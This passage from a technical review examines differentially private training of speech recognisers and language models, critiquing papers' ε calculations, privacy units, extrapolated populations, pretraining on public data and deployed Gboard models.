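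At a ratio of 10⁻⁴, the noise across all 255 million parameters forms a vector 1.6 times as long as the largest update any speaker can send. It looks tiny in the table because the table gives it per parameter.

No run with the real speakers came close to a useful privacy guarantee. Even the model trained with the most noise, which got a third of the words wrong, had a calculated ε of 33,000.

These huge values are probably overestimates. For all the real-speaker runs in the table, the accountant stopped at an α of 1.1, the lowest value it reports. At a noise-batch ratio of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the best α is about 1.001, and using it reduces ε from 1.1 million to about 60,000. For the noisiest run, a similar correction reduces ε from 33,000 to about 5,000. Neither corrected value meaningfully limits what an attacker could learn.

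### What if all 34,753 speakers took part in every round?

The small cohort is partly to blame for these values. At a fixed noise on the average, a larger cohort allows a larger noise multiplier (z), up to the ceiling set by the population. For a noise-batch ratio of 10⁻⁵, the ceiling is

z ≤ 0.00001 × 34,753 ≈ 0.35

If every speaker took part in every round, sampling would give no extra protection, and the privacy loss would add up over all 2,006 rounds at z = 0.35. Adding independent noise 2,006 times at this level protects a speaker as much as adding it once with z = 0.35/√2,006, or about 0.0078. For such a small z, ε is roughly 1/(2z²), which is about 8,300, plus a smaller term that depends on δ, which is about 800. The total of about 9,100 is far below the reported 11 million, but still too large to guarantee meaningful privacy.

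At the highest noise the researchers tried, the model already gets a third of the words wrong, and full participation would bring ε down to about 160. Reaching ε = 10 would take more than eight times that much noise. To reach that ε, the same recogniser would need about 40 times the highest noise tested if it were trained on Libriheavy's 6,736 readers, and about 120 times for LibriSpeech's 2,338. More hours from the same readers would not change these figures.

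Full participation would also require much more computing time. One private run with 1,024 speakers per round took 1,120 hours of processor time on high-end graphics chips. With 34 times as many speakers per round, it would take about 38,000 hours.

### How many speakers would be enough

At a noise-batch ratio of 10⁻⁵, about 2.9 million speakers would be enough for ε = 10 if all of them took part in every round. With more realistic cohorts, Pelikan and colleagues calculated an ε of 13 for 3.5 million speakers and 4.5 for 7 million. They conclude that private training of speech recognisers is viable with at least several million users.

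The table's rows for 3.5 million and 7 million speakers have the same noise multiplier, sampling rate, number of rounds and ε, so comparing them shows the benefit of doubling the number of speakers. With twice as many speakers, the noise on the average is half as large, and the estimated WER falls from 26.5% to 23.7%. With 69.5 million speakers and a somewhat weaker privacy guarantee (ε = 7.2), the estimated WER is 20.4%, 1.3 percentage points above that of the model without noise.

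The paper almost certainly has an error in the exponent of one ε, which makes it look as if far fewer people would be enough. For a noise-batch ratio of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with 1.7 million speakers, it lists an ε of 1.3. Three other rows have the same noise multiplier (1.024), sampling rate (2.95%), number of rounds (2,006) and δ, but all list an ε of 13. These four values determine ε, so 1.3 and 13 cannot both be right. Recalculating gives about 13.

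Pelikan and colleagues also ran the experiment in French and German, starting from models trained on a tenth of the speakers in each language:

| Language | Real speakers in private training | WER without noise | WER at 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Population and ε | WER at 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Population and ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 34,753 | 19.1% | 20.4% | 69.5 million, 7.2 | 23.7% | 7.0 million, 4.5 |
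| French | 6,171 | 15.2% | 16.0% | 46.3 million, 5.5 | 17.9% | 15.4 million, 1.9 |
| German | 6,415 | 11.0% | 12.0% | 48.1 million, 5.4 | 13.9% | 16.0 million, 1.8 |

The researchers call such populations realistic even for languages with little or moderate training data. That seems optimistic for small languages such as Estonian, which has about 1.1 million speakers. Even if all of them took part in every round, ε = 10 would require a noise-batch ratio of nearly 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the English model had a WER of 28.2% at that ratio.

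A better starting model helps too. When the researchers started from a model trained on all 961 hours of LibriSpeech instead of 100, the estimated English WER with 1.7 million speakers fell from 28.2% to 22.2%. That is lower than the estimate for the 100-hour model with 7 million speakers. But the 961-hour model already had a WER of 31.5% on Common Voice before training on any private data, so the private speakers contributed less of the final accuracy. The privacy guarantee also does not cover the 2,338 LibriSpeech readers.

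### A larger cohort or a larger population

Most of the extrapolations enlarge the cohort and the population together. The results for a noise-batch ratio of 10⁻⁵ make it possible to separate the two:

| Cohort | Population | z | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1.7 million | 0.51 | 72 |
| 51,200 | 17.4 million | 0.51 | 13 |
| 102,400 | 3.5 million | 1.02 | 13 |
| 204,800 | 7.0 million | 2.05 | 4.5 |
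| 204,800 | 69.5 million | 2.05 | 0.75 |

Reaching an ε of 13 takes 17.4 million speakers with a cohort of 51,200, but only 3.5 million, about a fifth as many, with a cohort of 102,400. The difference is this large because the smaller cohort leaves z near 0.5, where ε rises steeply as z falls.

Increasing the population alone has diminishing returns at low z. At a noise-batch ratio of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a cohort of 204,800 gives z = 0.61. ε is then 42 for 7 million speakers, 7.2 for 69.5 million and 3.7 for 695 million. The first tenfold increase cuts ε almost sixfold, but the second only halves it. The accounting method is partly responsible, as in the Reddit experiment, because about 3.6 of the final 3.7 comes from the term in the bound that does not depend on the population.

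### Why clipping each layer separately helped

All the English results above rely on per-layer clipping. With ordinary clipping and a noise-batch ratio of 3 × 10⁻⁶, the WER was 31.1%. The simplest form of per-layer clipping reduced it to 21.2%, and a refined form reduced it to 20.4%, both at the same ε. Without noise, the two kinds of clipping differed by only 0.2 points.

Ordinary clipping scales a speaker's whole update by one factor so that its length is at most C. In this recogniser, the changes to the attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different moments in the audio, were about a tenth as long as the changes to the normalisation parameters, which rescale signals between layers. Clipping preserved this imbalance, but the noise was equally large on every parameter, so it overwhelmed the changes in layers where they were small.

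Per-layer clipping gives each layer its own limit. If a model has H layers with limits C₁ to C_H, the developer chooses them so that

C₁² + C₂² + … + C_H² = C²

By the Pythagorean theorem, a speaker's whole update still has a length of at most C. The required noise and the privacy guarantee therefore stay the same, but large changes in one layer no longer cause the changes in other layers to be scaled down.

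The simplest version gives every layer the same limit, C/√H. The refined version makes each limit proportional to the square root of the number of parameters in the layer. The total noise on a layer grows in the same proportion, so every layer has the same maximum signal-to-noise ratio.

The server's optimiser, LAMB, allows very hard clipping because it rescales each layer's averaged update to suit the size of that layer's weights, so the absolute length of the update hardly matters. When no noise was added, the researchers could clip speakers' updates, which had an average length of 0.7, to 10⁻⁸ without harming the model. They used a limit of 0.01 to avoid rounding errors. However, LAMB enlarges the noise along with the signal, so the balance between layers has to be right before noise is added.

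Per-layer clipping greatly reduces the number of speakers needed. With ordinary clipping, the model had a WER of 31.1% at ε = 7.2 with an extrapolated 69.5 million speakers. With the refined per-layer version, it could tolerate 17 times as much noise and still reach 30.6%. At that noise level, the calculation requires only 1.7 million speakers, about 68 million fewer, and gives a stronger privacy guarantee of ε = 3.5.

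Per-layer clipping does not help every model equally. McMahan and colleagues had found no significant improvement from it on their small language model. In speech recognition, it lowered the WER by only 0.2 points in French and 0.1 in German at a noise-batch ratio of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The layers' updates were already better balanced in those languages. Pelikan and colleagues attribute this to more regular spelling, but they could not rule out an effect of the sampling rate, which was more than five times as high as in English. They ruled out the starting model as the cause, because per-layer clipping still helped in English with a different one.

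The researchers also added noise to one part of the network at a time. Noise in the feed-forward layers, which process each moment of audio separately, caused most of the harm. Halving the noise in those layers alone improved the model considerably, but the change invalidated the guarantee at the stated ε. Giving those layers a larger share of the clipping limit, which would have kept the guarantee, did not help.

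### Would millions of speakers train the same way?

The extrapolated guarantees assume that a model trained on millions of speakers would be about as accurate as one trained on 34,753 speakers with the same noise added to the average. This involves separate assumptions about the cohort and the population.

McMahan and colleagues had checked a 12.5-fold increase in the cohort, whereas going from 1,024 speakers to 204,800 is a 200-fold increase. A real run of that size would take about 224,000 processor-hours at the same processor time per speaker. Pelikan and colleagues tested larger cohorts only without noise. When training started from the 961-hour model, the WER was 16.7% with 1,024 speakers per round and 15.4% with 5,120. With a larger cohort, the model trains on more speech in the same number of rounds, so the extrapolated error rates may be too high.

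Noise could reverse this. In the language-model scaling study, small batches did better than large ones at a noise-batch ratio of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the range of the speech experiments. The effect was weaker in larger models, and the speech recogniser is fairly large, but the cause is unknown, so it is unclear whether the effect would appear here. A noisy run with a cohort of 5,120 would be a useful check and would take about 5,600 processor-hours.

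The evidence on population size is weaker. The noisy English runs used either 34,753 or 31,278 speakers, too small a difference to reveal any effect. The three languages allow a rough comparison. French and German had less than a fifth as many speakers as English, but at a noise-batch ratio of 10⁻⁵, noise raised WER by 2.7 points in French and 2.9 in German, compared with 4.6 in English. So there is no sign that a model needs many real speakers to tolerate noise. But the languages also differ in spelling, starting model and how hard they are to recognise, and any of these could hide an effect of population size.

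There are reasons to expect a larger population to help. In the experiment, each English speaker took part 59 times on average, and the model trained on the same few minutes of each speaker's audio again and again. With 69.5 million speakers, each would take part about six times, and the model would train on far more voices. Pelikan and colleagues cite Berrebbi and colleagues, who found that a speech recogniser learns more from many speakers with little audio each than from few speakers with a lot.

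A larger population may also be more varied, which makes training harder. To measure how much differences between speakers raise the error rate, the researchers shuffled the recordings so that each simulated user held a random mixture of voices. With 32 users per round and no added noise, this lowered the WER on Common Voice from 23.9% to 22.7%. The effect shrinks as the cohort grows, so it might be negligible with 200,000 speakers per round. But these measurements come from volunteers reading prepared sentences. Millions of phone users would speak spontaneously, in noisier places, and often without a reliable transcript to train on.

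The privacy calculation also assumes that each speaker enters a round independently, which makes the cohort size vary, but the experiments used a fixed cohort size. This mismatch is minor compared with the uncertainty about how a model would train on 200 to 2,000 times as many speakers. The 23.7% estimate for 7 million speakers is plausible, and it requires a smaller increase in population than the other main extrapolation.

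### Speech models that hide one recording

Two papers from Google report ε = 10 for large speech recognisers with far lower error rates. But their guarantees protect single recordings, and most speakers in their datasets contributed many recordings.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning for Large ASR Models*, fine-tuned an automatic speech recognition (ASR) model with more than 600 million parameters on LibriSpeech. The model's word error rate was 4.6% on the cleaner test set and 8.1% on the harder one, compared with 1.9% and 3.4% for full fine-tuning without privacy. Unlike Pelikan and colleagues, they did not need to assume a larger dataset.

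Much of their success came from training fewer parameters. Private tuning of the whole model gave WERs of 9.2% and 12.4%. Tuning only the bias terms lowered them to 6.1% and 9.1% with the same amount of computation. Bias terms are constants that the network adds to its signals, and they make up about 0.4% of the parameters. The researchers then improved the model's starting point by training it on 20,000 synthetic recordings, each with seven random words in one of four artificial voices, which produced the final result.

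They define neighbouring datasets as differing by a single data point, which for LibriSpeech is one recording. They chose δ = 3.52 × 10⁻⁶ to be smaller than one over the size of the training set, which suggests about 280,000 recordings. LibriSpeech has 2,338 speakers, so each has about 120 recordings on average. For a whole speaker, the group privacy rule gives ε = 1,200 and a bound on δ far above 1, which provides no privacy guarantee.

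*Training Large ASR Encoders with Differential Privacy* (2024) applies differential privacy at an earlier stage of training. Its 300-million-parameter model first learns from untranscribed audiobooks in the Libri-Light corpus, then learns to transcribe from LibriSpeech, which the paper treats as public. The privacy guarantee covers only the first stage, and it also protects only a single data sample.

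Even this weaker guarantee depends on extrapolation. The paper calculates ε = 10 on the assumption that the dataset, the batch and the noise multiplier all grow by the same factor:

| Pre-training on Libri-Light | Assumed growth of the dataset | WER, cleaner test | WER, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.43% | 11.23% |
| 1% of the data, treated as public | – | 3.88% | 8.94% |
| All of it, with more noise | 52 times | 3.78% | 8.41% |
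| All of it, with less noise | 530 times | 2.81% | 5.89% |
| All of it, without noise | – | 2.21% | 4.29% |

Both private models started from the model trained on the public 1%. With 52-fold growth in the data, training on the private recordings improved on that model by only 0.1 points on the cleaner test and 0.5 on the harder one. It made a substantial difference only with the lower noise, which requires 530 times as much data.

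The paper sets δ to n^−1.1 for an enlarged dataset of n recordings. A δ of 10⁻⁹ therefore implies about 150 million recordings in the enlarged dataset, which is 52 times the size of the real corpus, and about 2.9 million in the real corpus. Libriheavy, which adds transcripts to most of Libri-Light, has 6,736 readers, so each reader probably has around 400 recordings. If each new reader supplied as many, the general rule would turn an ε of 10 for a recording into an ε of about 4,000 for a reader.

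The public 1% is also a problem for protecting readers. If the researchers drew it at random from all the recordings, it contains about four recordings from the average reader, and the model would have learned from most of the voices without noise before private training began.

The paper does support one of Pelikan and colleagues' findings. At a noise multiplier of 0.001, per-layer clipping reduced the WER on the harder test from 8.62% to 6.02%. At a multiplier of 0.01, training with per-layer clipping failed completely until the researchers also froze the layers that had changed most during public training, which held about 1% of the parameters.

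Lin's University at Buffalo thesis on children's speech uses the same privacy unit but a much smaller population. It simulates two clinics, each with 1,889 samples, that train a shared copy of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, without exchanging recordings. Training with a noise multiplier of 1 lowered the WER from 45.4% to 21.3%, compared with 9.1% for ordinary tuning on the pooled data. When each clinic's model also looked up similar moments in the clinic's own stored recordings, the WER fell further to 11.1%.

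Lin gives ε = 4.9 at that noise level, but this value matches a shorter run of four rounds of 2,000 steps. The model with a WER of 21.3% trained for six rounds of 4,000 steps. Tripling the total number of steps raises ε to about 9.

Either value protects one sample. The two clinics hold 3,778 samples, or 10 to 14 per child, depending on whether the thesis set aside whole children or single samples for testing. For a child, the group privacy rule raises an ε of 9 to between 90 and 130, again with no useful limit on δ. The noise is spread over thousands of samples but is only large enough to hide one of them. Lin argues that this spreading makes per-sample privacy suitable for a study with few clients and large local datasets.

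The thesis proposes client-level privacy as future work, for when more clients take part. In this study a client is a clinic, so this would hide all of a clinic's children together. With two clinics, the noise would have to hide half of the data. Protecting one child at a time would be easier, but each clinic would still have fewer than 200 children over whom to spread the noise.

*User-Level Differential Privacy against Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition* (Feng, Peri and Narayanan, 2022) uses the whole person as the privacy unit when training models to recognise emotions in speech. User-level privacy reduced what an attacker could infer about a speaker's personal attributes from one model update, and the model remained useful. The protection weakened when the attacker saw more updates, as the theory predicts for a person who takes part repeatedly.

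## Experiments that try to manage with fewer people

A developer with a few thousand contributors usually cannot recruit millions more, so researchers have looked for ways to train despite the shortage. Some methods reduce the number of private contributors a task needs. Others add data from other people, whom the privacy guarantee may or may not cover.

### Pretraining on public data

The most common method is to train a model on public data without noise, then fine-tune it on the private data with differential privacy. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) cites a model that reached 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 1 after pretraining on 4 billion web images, compared with 39% for private training from scratch.

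Pretraining works because it leaves the model less to learn from the private data. Thaker, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain this with a simplified linear model in *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*. In their model, each image consists of d numbers, but every task, public or private, depends on the same k combinations of those numbers. A developer can find the combinations in public data and use the private data only to fit k weights. The number of private examples needed then grows with k instead of d. The private task's weights can differ completely from those of any public task, so the method can help even when public data alone is not enough to solve the private task.

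In one of their experiments, a pretrained model had to sort satellite images into 62 categories. Before any training on such images, it was right 1.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Private training from scratch reached only about 10% accuracy at small values of ε. When the researchers froze the pretrained network and privately trained only a final layer on top of it, accuracy came close to the 42% that the same method reaches without privacy. On microscope images of lymph nodes, where private training from scratch already worked fairly well, pretraining added at most about 4 percentage points.

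Even with pretraining, privacy requires more data. In *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned pretrained classifiers on a few images per class and measured how many images private training needed to match ordinary training on 5 or 10 per class. It needed 4 to 8 times as many at ε = 8 and 20 to 35 times as many at ε = 1. Lowering ε from 8 to 1 took about five times as much data, a trade-off between ε and data similar to the one in the BERT study.

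The multiplier was about the same for easy and hard datasets, but accuracy differed. On CIFAR-10, 100 images per class gave over 90% accuracy at ε = 1. According to Tramèr and colleagues, every CIFAR-10 class has an identical label in ImageNet, so the pretrained network had little left to learn. On SVHN, whose photographs of house numbers look much less like the pretraining data, 100 images per class gave just over 20% at ε = 2, compared with 10% for guessing.

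Tuning the whole network required 35 times as many images at ε = 1, and tuning only the final layer required 20 times as many. The whole network has at least a hundred times as many parameters as the final layer, so the worst-case bound √d/(Nε) would predict a gap of at least tenfold. The small gap suggests that fine-tuning a pretrained network changes it in relatively few important directions, even when all its parameters can change.

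All these multipliers apply to numbers of images, and the guarantee protects one image at a time, so they apply to people only if each person supplies one image. They are also somewhat optimistic, because Tobaben and colleagues set δ to one over the number of images, which is too lenient.

The same paper tests training with user-level privacy on photographs from 41,131 users. At ε = 2, a large pretrained network reached a mean average precision (a score for how well the model finds the images that belong to each label) of 59%, compared with 74.7% without privacy. Pretraining makes a population of this size usable, but the drop in the score is still large.

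### Public data also comes from people

Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such models private. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, can complete the phone number of a man they call Peter W., who had once included it in documents he sent to the government. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and advertised the result as private, the guarantee would cover the messages but not Peter W.'s phone number. GPT-2's training data also included a leaked chat log of several thousand messages about politics, which the people who wrote them never chose to publish.

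One reply is that the harm happened when the data went online, before anybody trained on it. Tramèr and colleagues answer that a model can spread personal details much more widely than an obscure web page does. Another is that companies only need to explain the guarantee better, but people already find differential privacy hard to understand, and many do not know what information about them is online.

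Pretraining reduces the number of private contributors needed, but it adds a far larger number of contributors whose data is unprotected. A developer could avoid this by pretraining only on carefully chosen sources or on data from people who have agreed to its use. Tramèr and colleagues consider it an open question whether that would work equally well.

Some methods may need very little public data. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026) uses public images to estimate which directions in the model's parameters matter most, and adjusts the private training accordingly. On a dataset of faces at ε = 2, it reached 69.3% accuracy with 50 public images, few enough to ask each person pictured for consent. Using up to 5,000 images changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point. Pretraining on the same public images gave the smallest benefit per image of the methods compared.

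Tramèr and colleagues also suspect that the usual tests overstate how useful pretraining is, since public and private data often come from the same part of the web. Thaker and colleagues wrote their paper in reply to this second objection, and their satellite results are good evidence against it, but they do not address the privacy of the public data. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes how the two objections conflict, because public data that more closely resembles the private data gives better results but is harder to consider harmless.

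Pretraining can even hurt if the public data is too different from the private data. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves for a simple network that the error after private fine-tuning grows with this difference and can exceed the error of training from scratch. Developers can look for public data that matches better, but comparing it with the private data uses part of the privacy budget. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) therefore sets aside part of the private data to choose a mixture of public datasets and fine-tunes on the rest. The final model improves even though it is fine-tuned on fewer private examples.

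### Borrowing contributors from another app

In *Population Expansion for Training Language Models with Private Federated Learning*, Koga, Song and colleagues (2023) looked for more people to train on and gave them the same privacy protection as the original group. Their motivating example is a voice assistant for a language such as Swahili. Few phones hold transcribed Swahili speech, but many more hold typed Swahili messages, which could help train the assistant's language model.

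To imitate this, the researchers, who did the work at Apple, combined the transcripts of 68,312 Common Voice contributors with posts by about 615,000 Reddit users. Common Voice contributors thus made up a tenth of the total. The model, a small recurrent network, had to predict the words of the Common Voice transcripts, with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ throughout:

| Training data | Cohort | Test perplexity |
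|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 500 | 320 |
| Common Voice | 5,000 | 241 |
| Both together | 5,000 | 303 |
| Both together, weighted | 5,000 | 234 |
| Reddit first, then Common Voice | 5,000, then smaller | 218 |
| Weighted Reddit first, then Common Voice | 5,000, then smaller | 203 |

With a cohort of 500, the noise overwhelms the updates. Drawing 5,000 people from the small population helps a lot, but in practice it would be slow, because a phone can take part only while it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. If an unavailable phone takes an average time of 1/λ to become available and join, the expected wait for a cohort of C out of N phones is at most

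C/(λ(N − C))

Suppose 1/λ is one day. About 41,000 of the Common Voice contributors were in the training set, so a cohort of 5,000 could take up to 3.3 hours to assemble, and 2,000 rounds could take nine months. Including the Reddit users raises the pool to about 410,000 people and lowers the maximum time to 18 minutes per round, or 25 days in total.

Simply adding the Reddit users gives a perplexity of 303, because nine-tenths of the training data is then Reddit posts. Instance weighting corrects for this by making the model learn more from posts that resemble the transcripts. If p_C is the probability of a text among Common Voice transcripts and p_R its probability among Reddit posts, a Reddit post gets the weight

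p_C/(0.1 · p_C + 0.9 · p_R)

A post that is equally likely in both has a weight of 1. One that is ten times as likely in Common Voice has a weight of 5.3, and one that is a tenth as likely has a weight of 0.11. The researchers estimated these probabilities from word frequencies. Collecting the frequencies privately used 0.8 of the total ε of 2, leaving 1.2 for training.

The best method trained on weighted Reddit posts for 1,000 rounds and then on Common Voice for another 1,000. Nobody's data was in both datasets, so each stage could use the full privacy budget.

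The paper's headline improvement of 13% to 30% comes from comparisons with weaker baselines. Compared with a full cohort from the small population, the best method lowered perplexity by 16%. In a second experiment, which used posts from stock-market forums to help a model for news forums, the improvement was only 3%, so the shorter wait is the more dependable benefit. Real voice requests may also differ more from typed text than the prepared sentences in Common Voice do.

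Koga and colleagues reduced the number of people who must have the rare kind of data, but not the total number of people needed, and their privacy guarantee still covers everyone. They calculated the noise for a cohort of 5,000 but trained with 400 people per round, so the accuracies rely on the same shortcut as in the Reddit experiment of McMahan and colleagues.

### Synthetic text from 1,250 clients

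Private training needs so many people partly because the noise has to cover every parameter of the model. Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *PrE-Text*, avoided this by asking each client (one person's device) only to judge texts that a public model had written. The method works as follows:

1. The server collects up to 2,048 sample texts from public sources.
2. Each client counts how many of its own texts are closest in meaning to each sample, and adds noise to the counts. The server sees only the total over all clients.
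3. The server keeps the samples with the most votes, rewrites parts of them with a public model and sends them out again.
4. After 11 rounds, a larger public model writes two million texts in the style of the winners, and the server trains the final model on those.

The last step causes no further privacy loss, because it uses only results that are already private. The final model has 82 million parameters, while each client reports at most 2,048 counts. If every number gets the same amount of noise, the norm of the noise vector is 200 times smaller for the counts than for the parameters.

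The experiments had 1,250 training clients and a guarantee for each client's whole dataset. The table gives the share of next tokens that the final model predicted correctly on four kinds of text:

| Method | Jobs | Forums | Microblogs | Coding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text, no private data | 70.2% | 66.1% | 66.9% | 63.3% |
| Private training on devices, ε = 1.29 | 70.3% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 64.5% |
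| PrE-Text, ε = 1.29 | 71.8% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| PrE-Text, ε = 7.58 | 72.1% | 67.3% | 68.0% | 65.6% |
| Synthetic text, no privacy | 73.0% | 68.4% | 68.9% | 68.0% |

On three of the four datasets, private training on the devices did barely better or slightly worse than using no private data, as the theory predicts for 1,250 people. At ε = 1.29, PrE-Text achieved between a third and just over half of the improvement that the private data could give without privacy protection. A higher ε hardly helped, which suggests that noise was no longer the main limit.

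This is one of the few results with a strong guarantee for each person and a small real population, but the test conditions were favourable. The job, forum and microblog texts came from the same web crawl as the public starting samples, and the public models may have been trained on them. The researchers also assigned those texts to clients at random, so the clients were far more alike than real people are. The private data added 1 to 2 percentage points of accuracy in total, and the rest of the model's ability came from public models. The paper acknowledges that the people whose data is in the public training data get no protection.

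The researchers also used the synthetic text to fine-tune LLaMA-2-7B, a model too large for phones. On job texts its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 52.2% at ε = 1.29. This comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on synthetic text made without private data, so some of the gain may come from training on that kind of text rather than from the private data.

A successor, *POPri* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), makes better use of the clients' votes. Clients score several texts written for the same prompt, and the server then trains the text generator itself to prefer the higher-scoring ones, so low-scoring texts are useful too. On abstracts from the biology site bioRxiv at ε = 1, POPri closed 68% of the gap between using no private data and using it without privacy protection. Earlier synthetic-data methods closed 52%, and private training on devices closed 10%. But the bioRxiv dataset has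 about 57,000 clients, so the result does not show that POPri would work with 1,250.

Iterative methods also pose a problem for small groups, because the same people must answer in every round. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) lists repeated participation among the drawbacks of these methods on phones. A large service can ask different users each time, but PrE-Text asked all 1,250 clients 11 times. *Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2026) adapts voting to groups of institutions. Those with enough computing power privately fine-tune a text generator, and the others only vote on its output.

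### Medical studies with few patients

Some medical studies seem to have trained accurate private models without a large population. In *Differential privacy enables fair and accurate AI-based analysis of speech disorders*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on recordings of 1,979 German speakers. At ε = 7.51, its accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 99.1% without privacy. Pelikan and colleagues had 34,753 speakers and could not get ε below 33,000 for a speech recogniser. The two results are compatible because the problem in the German study was much easier in several ways.

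The most important difference is the privacy unit. The paper says it considers "per-patient privacy", but it defines neighbouring datasets as differing in a single record, clips the gradient of each record, and draws records rather than patients. Each speaker contributed several recordings. With only two recordings per patient, the group privacy rule gives an ε of 15 and a bound on δ of 1.8, which is no guarantee. The chosen δ of 0.001 is also too large for 1,979 people, because it exceeds 1/N, which is about 0.0005.

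The task was also easy. The classifier had to distinguish healthy speech from dysarthria (poor control of the speech muscles), dysglossia (speech problems caused by the shape of the mouth or throat) and cleft lip and palate. Of the 1,025 healthy speakers in the training set, 1,015 were under 30, as were all 327 with a cleft. At least 231 of the 248 speakers with dysarthria and 373 of the 379 with dysglossia were 30 or older. The patients with clefts named pictures, while those with dysarthria or dysglossia read a fable aloud. A model could therefore separate these groups quite well by age or by the words spoken, without recognising any disorder.

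The reported accuracy is an average over four yes-or-no questions, one for each class. Always giving the more common answer would score about 76%. The private model did much better than that, but privacy raised the error rate about fivefold, from 0.9% to 4.7%. The network also started from weights trained on ImageNet, with the recordings converted into pictures of their sound frequencies.

Noise reduced accuracy more where fewer people shared a pattern. In detecting clefts, private training lowered accuracy by 3.7 points for children, with 290 affected children in the training set. For patients aged 15 to 29, with 37 in the training set, it lowered accuracy by 10.3 points. The second figure is rough because the test set had only 21 such patients.

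Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues then tried a much smaller population: 100 Spanish speakers, half of them with Parkinson's disease, of whom 80 were in the training set. Accuracy fell from 81.8% without privacy to 69.5% at ε = 7.4, where guessing would give 50%. It recovered to 78.8% at ε = 4.4 when they first trained the network to tell men from women in 363 hours of LibriSpeech. But much of the learning then came from 921 English readers whom the privacy guarantee does not cover. The test set also had only 20 speakers, so the remaining difference of 3 points is less than one speaker's share of the test.

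Chest radiographs offer stronger evidence that private medical models can work, but the datasets include many patients. Tramèr and colleagues describe a study in which models pretrained on large public image collections and fine-tuned privately on the hospital datasets CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR came close to the best non-private results. Each dataset covers about 65,000 patients. CheXpert has 224,316 images, more than three per patient on average, so a guarantee for one image gives a typical patient much weaker protection. The study didn't train a private model from scratch, so it is hard to tell how much the pretraining contributed.

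Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues cite other radiograph studies that found only slightly lower accuracy with private training. Finding signs of disease in an X-ray is also easier for a model than transcribing unscripted speech, because the model chooses from a short list of findings and thousands of patients may show the same one.

### Replacing each speaker's voice

Changing the voice before anyone else receives the recording is the only method here that gives the same guarantee to one speaker as to a million. Tsaprazlis and colleagues tested this form of local privacy in 2026. Their system transcribes a recording, represents the voice as 2,048 numbers, alters those numbers, and has a speech synthesiser read the transcript in the altered voice.

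Adding noise to the 2,048 numbers works badly. The researchers clip the list to a length of 18.5, so two voices can differ by up to 37, and the noise has an average length of 2,048 × 37/ε. At ε = 10 that is about 7,600, which is about 400 times the length of the longest possible voice description. The noise is as large as the voice description until ε reaches about 4,700. As ε falls below about 2,600, an attacker's average error rate stops rising, and the researchers suspect that the remaining privacy comes from the synthesiser failing on voices unlike any it has learned. Even with ε near 2,600, an attacker who wrongly accepted 1% of strangers could still recognise 20% to 30% of the true matches when the spoken text was the same.

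Choosing a substitute voice works much better. The system compares the speaker with 527 public donors and picks one with probability proportional to e^(εs/4), where s is the donor's similarity to the speaker, from −1 to 1. Up to about ε = 100, the attacker did no better than guessing, whether the system chose a new donor for every recording or one donor per speaker. Above that, choosing a new donor for every recording became risky, because the system kept picking the few donors most like the speaker.

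The drawback is that a substitute voice sounds only slightly like the speaker when ε is low enough to give a meaningful guarantee. In a separate test with 100,000 artificial voices blended from the donors, the average similarity between the original and the substitute was 0.004 for a random choice, 0.22 at ε = 10 and 0.67 at ε = 50. The formal guarantee at ε = 50 is nearly worthless, and the researchers did not run attacks on this larger set of voices.

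The words were well preserved, with word error rates below 8%, and software could still identify what a speaker was asking for. Added noise made emotional speech sound more neutral, while substitute voices preserved emotion about equally well at every ε. But the privacy guarantee covers only the voice, so a speaker's vocabulary and phrasing could still identify them. It also does not protect the donors, whose real voices appear in the released recordings.

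These experiments tested how useful the altered recordings are to existing software, but did not train a new speech recogniser on them. A recogniser trained this way would be exposed only to the donors' voices, however many people had contributed recordings. The method would suit a clinic even less, because the synthesiser receives only the words and the substitute voice, so the slurring or hesitation that a doctor wants to study would mostly disappear.

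## Deployed systems and the populations behind them

Millions of people use phone companies' software every day, so these companies don't have the shortage of contributors that a clinic has. Google trains language models for Gboard, its phone keyboard, on what people type. The models suggest next words and rank possible corrections. They have roughly 1 to 10 million parameters, small enough to run on a phone.

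*Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) announced the first of these models with a formal user-level guarantee. The model predicts Spanish words for users in Spain. Training ran for 2,000 rounds over six days with a cohort of 6,500 phones, and each phone could take part at most once every 24 hours. A 2020 version had also used clipping and noise but lacked a strong guarantee because Google could not draw phones at random from the whole population. The 2022 model avoided this problem by using correlated noise.

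Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, estimate the Spanish population at 4.21 million phones. Training used 13 million contributions, an average of about three per phone, but the privacy guarantee has to cover the phone that contributes most often. Each phone had to skip at least 313 rounds between contributions, so it could contribute up to seven times.

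The guarantee protects everything on one phone, so it is weaker for someone who types on two.

### Zero-concentrated differential privacy

Google stated the guarantee as ρ = 0.81 in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a related measure with a single number. Both measures limit the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between a model's probability with one person's data and its probability without it. An (ε, δ) guarantee caps this loss at ε, with a small allowance for exceptions. A zCDP guarantee limits the whole distribution of the loss. For every α above 1, it requires that

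average of e^((α−1) · loss) ≤ e^((α−1)αρ)

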